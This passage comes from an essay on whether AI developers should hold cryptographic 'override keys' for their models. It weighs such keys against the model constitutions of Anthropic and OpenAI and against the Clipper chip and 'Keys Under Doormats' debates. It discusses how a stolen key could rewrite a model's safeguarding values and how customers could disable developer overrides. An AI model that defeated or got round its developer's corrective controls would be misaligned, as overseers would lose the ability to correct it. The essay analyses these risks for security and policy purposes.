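In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to trust the company more than the businesses and people who use Claude. It also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because people may imitate the company to manipulate the model. Anthropic normally does not interrupt conversations, so such a message should be unusual. Claude is also asked to be more cautious about instructions that loosen its behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. That principle is sensible for override commands too, because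 a stolen key would do much less damage if it could only make a model more cautious.

Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the instruction genuinely comes from Anthropic. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at the company is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. An override key could defeat this safeguard, because a thief with the weights and the key could command the model to change the values that make it stop. Anthropic also writes that it hopes to establish trusted communication with Claude in both directions, which suggests that it did not consider verification solved.

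The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from. The highest level, root, consists of rules in the document itself, and no message can override them, not even a system message from OpenAI. An inference-time override key that could change any value would contradict this. To change a root rule, OpenAI would have to revise the document and train its models on the new version. The document allows system messages to change lower-ranking rules, and OpenAI's software controls who can send these messages, so they resemble an override outside the weights.

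The Model Spec says the assistant should pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the document itself. It specifically rules out revenue for OpenAI, self-preservation and gathering resources as goals in themselves. A model secretly trained to favour OpenAI would violate this rule. But the Model Spec, like Anthropic's constitution, describes intended behaviour, and outsiders can't confirm from either document that a particular model has no hidden trigger.

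### The Clipper chip and *Keys Under Doormats*

Governments sought secret access to other people's systems long before AI developers did. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies so that investigators with legal authority could collect both parts and listen in. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could read it. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the block passed a check.

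The US government's Clipper chip encrypted phone calls and sent with each one a block of data that let investigators decrypt it. A checksum was meant to stop users from tampering with the block, but it was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed, about once in 65,536 attempts. The call was then still encrypted, but investigators could not use the block to decrypt it. Few people bought the devices, and by 1996 the plan had failed. Customers who run a language model on their own machines can similarly disable the developer's override and keep using the model.

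In 2015, officials in the United States and Britain were again asking for access to encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They raised three main technical objections to this "exceptional access", and each applies to override keys to some extent.

"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper on government access to encrypted communications, argued that such access would reverse good security practice, especially the practice of deleting encryption keys immediately after use so that they can't be stolen later. Override keys have the same problem, because each must be kept for as long as any copy of the model that accepts it exists. The paper also argued that access systems add complexity, which causes security failures. A signed override needs a reliable clock, a record of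 which model it is for, and software that checks both. Microsoft's loss of a signing key in 2023 did so much damage partly because its software did not check what the key was for. The paper's last objection was that access keys become valuable targets, as a root key that commands every copy of a popular model certainly would.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker in other respects. The chip threatened the secrecy of private conversations, and anyone who stole its keys could have decrypted calls recorded years earlier. A stolen override key does not reveal past conversations but lets the thief change what a model does from then on, which could be worse or better depending on what the model is used for. Governments also wanted access to every company's products, which would have left users with no alternative, while an override key covers only one developer's own models. The developer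 already decides those models' values in training, so the key gives it hardly any new power on its own servers.

An override key resembles exceptional access more closely when the model runs on customers' machines, because the developer would keep a power that customers normally expect to end when they take delivery. Even there, the developer does not need to store a secret for each customer, as the Clipper agencies did. A signature key puts only public information in the product, so the 2015 objections about stored decryption keys apply less strongly. Software companies have long held signing keys for updates, and although thieves sometimes steal them, most security experts think signed updates are worth the risk. Customers can usually see that an update has arrived, test it and decline it. A developer that let customers do the same with override commands would answer much of the objection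 to exceptional access, but it could no longer correct a model against its operator's wishes.
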